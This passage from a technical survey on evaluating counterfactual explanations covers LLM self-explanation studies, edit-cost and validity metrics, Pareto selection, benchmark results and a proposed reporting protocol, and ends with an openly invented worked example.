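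The check can also count a flip as confirmed when the edits didn't change the second model's label. Bechtoldt and Bender's formula only requires the second model to give the changed graph the desired label, which it may already have given to the original. Comparing the second model's labels before and after the edits would remove these cases.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write its own counterfactual without a retrieval method or an image editor. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations from seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They asked each model to make a prediction, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then to change the case so that its prediction would be reversed. They then submitted the changed case to the model in a new conversation to check whether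 it made the opposite prediction.

The researchers kept the datasets simple enough to run each model on every possible combination of values. The income dataset had 1,920 combinations. They therefore knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction, which is rarely possible with pictures or molecules.

When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, an average of 97.14% of the changes on the income data flipped the prediction. When it asked for the smallest possible change, the average fell to 36.30%, and the models' edits were usually too small to change their own predictions. These edits would look sensible to a reader, but the explanations would be wrong to say that they changed the prediction.

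The larger edits were valid but often uninformative. OpenAI's o3 made edits that flipped its prediction every time on all three datasets. But when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the data, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such a house is obviously expensive, so the edit doesn't show the point at which the model's prediction changes. Even when prompted to make minimal changes, no model found the smallest valid change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

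A semantic measure of distance did not solve the problem. When Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to minimise the distance between sentence embeddings of the two house descriptions, the validity of its counterfactuals fell from 100% to 11.88%, compared with 15.21% when they used a simple measure based on the numbers. Random variation in the predictions doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals failed with every version.

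Developers have since replaced the models in this study with much stronger ones, so the percentages may be out of date. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues did find one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), which covered a wider range of model sizes. They tested ten open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to reverse their own answers. Each doubling in size raised the flip rate by about 12 percentage points. On the film reviews, the average flip rate for the Llama models rose from 4% for the smallest to 89% for the largest.

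Kalyvas and colleagues also measured where the edits fell. Their texts come with passages that people had marked as evidence for the right answer, and the new score is a precision:

precision = edits inside the marked evidence / all edits

If a model changes four words and three of them are in marked passages, it scores 0.75. Larger models scored higher, but the best score on either task was 0.613, so almost four in ten edits fell outside the marked passages.

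High precision does not guarantee a flip. In one version of the experiment, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only some of them. With Qwen 2.5 32B on the film reviews, this raised precision from 0.425 to 0.602 and the edited text's closeness to the original from 0.742 to 0.897, but the flip rate fell from 92.0% to 82.4%. The explanations became smaller and easier for people to accept, but a larger share of them were false.

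Kalyvas and colleagues write that the instruction to list words first lowers the flip rate, but in their figures the rate was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 of 20 cases. It fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models and rose slightly on both for the largest Llama model. Precision and closeness rose much more consistently than the flip rate.

The precision score compares the edits with human judgement, so it has the same limitation as motif proximity. If a model rates a review as positive because it mentions a famous director, a faithful counterfactual would change the director's name. Readers would not have marked the name as evidence, so the edit would lower the score.

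Kalyvas and colleagues measure faithfulness by the flip rate, but it doesn't show which edits mattered. One of their sample prompts contains a review that calls a film dull and predictable and says it failed to engage the audience. The edited version calls the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising, and the label changes to positive. Any one of the three changes might have been enough. Finding out would require restoring the original words one at a time and running the model again.

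## How to report count, cost and fidelity together

Edit count, semantic cost and flip rate measure different things, so anyone choosing between explanations may want to merge them into one score. Filandrianos and colleagues, for example, divide the change in the classifier's output by the semantic cost and call the result the significance of a transformation.

The score can be higher for a change that leaves the decision as it was than for one that reverses it. Changing the output by 0.2 at a cost of 1 scores 0.2, while changing it by 0.9 at a cost of 9 scores only 0.1. If the classifier gave the desired class a probability of 0.05, the first change raises it to 0.25 and the second to 0.95, so only the second is likely to flip the decision. The score also uses only the size of the change in output, not its direction, so a change that raises the probability of the original class can score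 as well as one that reverses the decision.

### A path to the other class

Filandrianos and colleagues avoid the first problem by searching for a path. They connect every pair of pictures in the collection and set the length of each connection to the cost divided by the change in output, which is the inverse of the score. The explanation is the shortest path from the original picture to any picture in the desired class. A change that doesn't flip the decision can therefore be part of the explanation, but not its last step.

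In the example, the lower-cost change has a length of 5 and the higher-cost one a length of 10. A path that begins with the lower-cost change still has to raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.95. That costs at least 8, because no route can cost less than the direct change. It therefore adds at least 8/0.7, or about 11.4, to the path's length, so the direct route is shorter. The same holds whenever each step moves a single output value in the same direction, because the direct change then has the combined effect of the steps and costs no more than they do together.

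A path with several steps can be shorter than a direct change only if the output swings back and forth or, with many classes, changes direction. Suppose the probability of the desired class goes from 0.4 to 0 and then to 0.6, and each step costs 1. The two steps have a combined length of 4.2, while a direct change at a cost of 2 has a length of 10. The search would then recommend the two-step path, although its first step increases the classifier's confidence in its original answer.

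One published path, from "bedroom" to "computer room", first adds a person and then two more people and two more laptops. Filandrianos and colleagues found the explanations for their computer-generated shapes not very intuitive and attributed this to their form as a sequence of pictures. The later set-based method from *Choose your Data Wisely* drops the ratio and retrieves the lowest-cost picture that already belongs to the desired class.

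### Keeping the measures apart

That method treats validity as a condition, and the same approach works with any number of other measures. Candidates that don't flip the decision are excluded first. Among the rest, one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) used nine methods to generate 82 candidate counterfactuals for one person's census record. They discarded five that did not change the prediction and another 18 that altered the person's race, sex or native country, which they had ruled out changing. Removing dominated candidates reduced the remaining 59 to a Pareto front of 13.

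The validity test has to come first because a candidate that doesn't flip the decision can still score well on the other measures. When Stępka and colleagues skipped the filters for validity and forbidden changes, only 24% to 54% of the selected counterfactuals flipped the decision, depending on the dataset, although about 83% of all candidates did. Their three measures give higher scores to candidates that are close to the original, close to real data and surrounded by cases with the same predicted label, and a barely altered copy of the original can do well on all three.

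Testing validity only after computing the Pareto front can discard valid changes. Suppose an invalid change needs one edit at a cost of 2, while two valid changes need one edit at a cost of 8 and two edits at a cost of 4. The invalid change dominates both valid ones, so the front contains only the invalid change, and the validity test then leaves nothing to report. In *P2CE*, Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026) make the same point about candidates that don't resemble real data. Their method rejects these during the search and returns a front based on the average change, the largest change and the number of changed features. They keep these measures separate because people differ in which changes they find easy to make.

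There is still a trade-off between validity and cost over a whole dataset. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes a method that gives each aim a weight. On three datasets, a higher weight on cost usually produced smaller changes and a lower flip rate. An average cost therefore means little without its flip rate.

A front of 13 candidates may be too large to show anyone. Stępka and colleagues pick one candidate by combining the best value on each measure into an imaginary ideal point, then choosing the candidate nearest to it. This brings back a single score, which weights the measures equally and has a scale that depends on which candidates are present. The choice also depends on how "nearest" is defined. On a dataset of German credit applications, three common definitions led to explanations that changed 4.4, 5.0 and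 6.1 features on average.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no clear guideline for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking their validity. Stefanowski suggests showing people the whole Pareto front when it is small, since they can make the trade-off themselves, and using the ideal point only when the front is large.

### No overall winner in a controlled comparison

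*CEL*, published in July 2026, benchmarks 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data splits, models and measures, so any conflicts between measures are less likely to come from differences in experimental setup. No method was best overall. Among the methods that explain single decisions, CADEX made the smallest changes, DiCE changed the fewest features, and PPCEF and CCHVAE combined near-perfect validity with realistic results.

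Some methods made small changes partly because they often failed. T-CREx, which explains decisions for groups of similar cases, produced closer counterfactuals than GLANCE but had a very low success rate. AReS, which looks for rules that apply to everyone, also made relatively small changes when it succeeded, but on one census dataset it succeeded for only 17% of cases.

*CEL* recommends choosing a method according to the application. Its evidence comes from tabular data, and none of its measures weights changes by meaning or tests whether each change was necessary. It therefore supports separate reporting in general but does not show how to report semantic costs. The protocol below extends its approach to graphs. Published studies already use several of these steps, and the rest are inferred from the failures described in earlier sections.

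### Fix the description and publish the prices

Researchers should settle which objects, relations and labels a description contains before comparing explanations, because a different description can change every count. *CEL* does the equivalent for tables by fixing how features are encoded and how they may change. Publishing the scene graphs would let others repeat the calculation. This is a proposal, as are the software details below.

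The next step is to publish the full edit cost function. *Graph Kernels* (2020), a survey of methods for comparing graphs, describes the freedom to choose edit costs as both an advantage and a disadvantage, because someone has to set them carefully. *GEDAN* (2025), which introduces a neural estimator of graph edit distance, is a useful example because it includes a table of the costs of inserting and deleting nodes and edges in each of five settings. Reporting a semantic cost function also requires stating the version of the hierarchy, the rule for substitutions and how object edits are weighted against relation edits. Readers also need to know whether the software finds the exact minimum cost and how it breaks ties.

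A phrase such as "standard edit costs" is not enough, because two of the sets Blumenthal gives for molecules can rank the same counterfactuals differently. One set assigns 2.75 to deleting an atom and 0.825 to deleting a bond, and the other assigns 2 and 1. Suppose one counterfactual deletes an atom and its only bond, while another deletes four bonds. Under the first set they cost 3.575 and 3.3, so deleting the four bonds is the smaller change. Under the second they cost 3 and 4, so deleting the atom and its bond is the smaller change.

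### Give four figures and every denominator

A report should give the validity over all inputs, the smallest possible edit count, the semantic cost and the number of edits on the cheapest path. Dimitriou and colleagues already report the last two side by side. We infer that the smallest count is also needed because the cheapest path may contain extra edits. Because the smallest count is hard to compute for large graphs, researchers may have to give an upper bound and label it as one.

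Researchers should state the denominator when they report validity. Suppose a method receives 200 inputs, returns a changed version of 160 and flips the decision for 120. Its flip rate is 60% of all inputs but 75% of the versions it returned. Abrate and colleagues divide by the number of graphs in the dataset, so a graph for which the method finds no counterfactual counts as a failure. For retrieved pictures, researchers should also state whether the rate refers to the retrieved picture, which is valid by construction, or to the original after the edits.

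Average count and cost include only the cases for which a method found a counterfactual, so they should be reported with coverage, the share of such cases. In the German credit data, the method CEM had the lowest average distance that Stępka and colleagues measured, 0.62, but it found counterfactuals for only 13% of the cases. DiCE averaged 1.69 and found counterfactuals for all of them. On a dataset of criminal defendants, ActionableRecourse had an average distance of 0.07 and a coverage that rounds to 0.00. With 250 test cases, that average must come from a single person.

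Stępka and colleagues print the coverage beside the distances, which makes such cases easy to spot. A fairer comparison would also report the average distance over only the inputs that every method solved, and the number of those inputs. This suggestion is an inference, and its drawback is that the inputs every method can solve are probably the easy ones.

### Repeat the ranking with other prices

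*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* notes that methods with different distance measures may return different explanations. Researchers can find out how much this matters by ranking the same candidates under a second cost function. Kendall's tau summarises the agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Five candidates make ten pairs, so if the rankings disagree about the order of two pairs, τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Jain and colleagues use this measure to compare estimated distances with true ones. Using it to compare two cost functions is a proposal. Filandrianos and colleagues planned a related test, replacing WordNet with ConceptNet, another source of knowledge.

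The coefficient can stay close to 1 when the top candidate changes, even though only that change affects which picture the method retrieves. For example, if two rankings of 100 candidates differ only in the order of the top two, τ is 0.9996. A report should therefore also give the share of inputs for which the top candidate changes.

Uniform cost is a natural second function because it shows whether the semantic costs affect the result at all. A second set of semantic costs then shows whether their exact values matter. Some of these variations could come from the settings in *GEDAN*, such as doubling the cost of node edits or edge edits. One of its settings makes insertions cost twice as much as deletions, and another does the reverse. If substitution costs stay the same, both settings select the same edits for any given pair of graphs, but they can rank candidates differently because higher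 insertion costs penalise pictures that contain more objects.

### Test the edits and ask people

The next step is to apply the edits to the original and undo them one at a time, as some published studies already do in part. If an edit is unnecessary, researchers should remove it and recalculate the count and cost so that it doesn't affect the explanation's ranking. They should also check the trimmed version, because it may no longer match any real picture or possible molecule.

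Asking people to judge an explanation is a separate test. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found no standard protocol. They warn that an explanation can be faithful to the model without seeming plausible to people, and vice versa. When an explanation looks strange, a person can't tell whether it is wrong or correctly describes a flawed model. People should therefore judge whether an explanation is clear and whether the change seems small, while tests on the model determine whether the explanation is true.

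Who takes a survey can affect its result. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose between explanations of how a network recognised animals. The method ProtoPNet scored highest overall, with 1,045 points against 763 for ACE and 643 for RISE, but respondents with no experience of such methods preferred ACE. A pilot had shown that differences in graphic style confused people, so the survey displayed every explanation in the same format. These explanations were highlighted regions rather than counterfactuals, but both lessons should carry over. A survey meant to compare count with cost should use pairs of counterfactuals that the two measures rank differently.

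### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a classifier labels an ingredient of a hand cream "skin irritant". The ingredient is represented as a graph, with chemical groups as nodes and the links between them as edges. Inserting or deleting a group costs 3, inserting or deleting a link costs 1, and substituting a group costs 2 if the groups are closely related and 9 if they are unrelated. Three changes flip the label, and undoing any one replacement restores it. The researchers also train ten other models to imitate the classifier and count how many change their label too. All the figures in the table are invented.

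| Change | Smallest count | Edits on cheapest path | Semantic cost | Cost with other prices | Second models that also switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated group | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Two related groups | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Three related groups | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 of 10 |

Replacing one unrelated group has the smallest count, replacing two related groups has the lowest cost, and replacing three has the most support from the second models. No change dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. The unrelated group is attached by a single link. Deleting the group and its link and inserting new ones costs 8, while a direct substitution costs 9, so the lowest-cost path has four edits even though one would be enough.

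The column of alternative semantic costs halves the cost of inserting or deleting a group to 1.5. Replacing two related groups still has the lowest cost, but the other two changes swap ranks, so τ between the two rankings is 0.33. One could report with some confidence which change has the lowest cost, but not which comes second. Switching from uniform costs to the original semantic costs changes the top candidate, and τ is −0.33.

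Single scores would hide all this, and different scores would also rank the changes differently. If the three changes lower the classifier's output by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, their significance is 0.075, 0.125 and 0.15, so replacing three groups ranks first. Replacing two groups ranks first under the ideal point method, applied with straight-line distance to the smallest count, the semantic cost and the second models.

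Which change to show depends on who is asking, and the following choices are judgements that no study has tested. A customer who wants to know why the ingredient got its label should see the replacement of two related groups, which shows that the classifier would not have flagged a close chemical relative. The explanation should add that this describes the classifier, not the ingredient's effect on skin.

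A developer looking for faults should start with the single unrelated group. It flips the prediction of this classifier but of only two of its ten imitators, so it may expose a quirk of this model. The three-group replacement is useful for comparison because it probably reflects something the classifier learned more generally.

A chemist looking for a milder ingredient should see the counterfactual that replaces three related groups, provided the resulting molecule is stable and can be made. All ten of the second models could share the classifier's mistakes, so only a laboratory test can show whether the new molecule is milder. The chemist should also set the edit costs. If one of the three replacements is hard to make, a cost of 2 is too low and the ranking should be recalculated.
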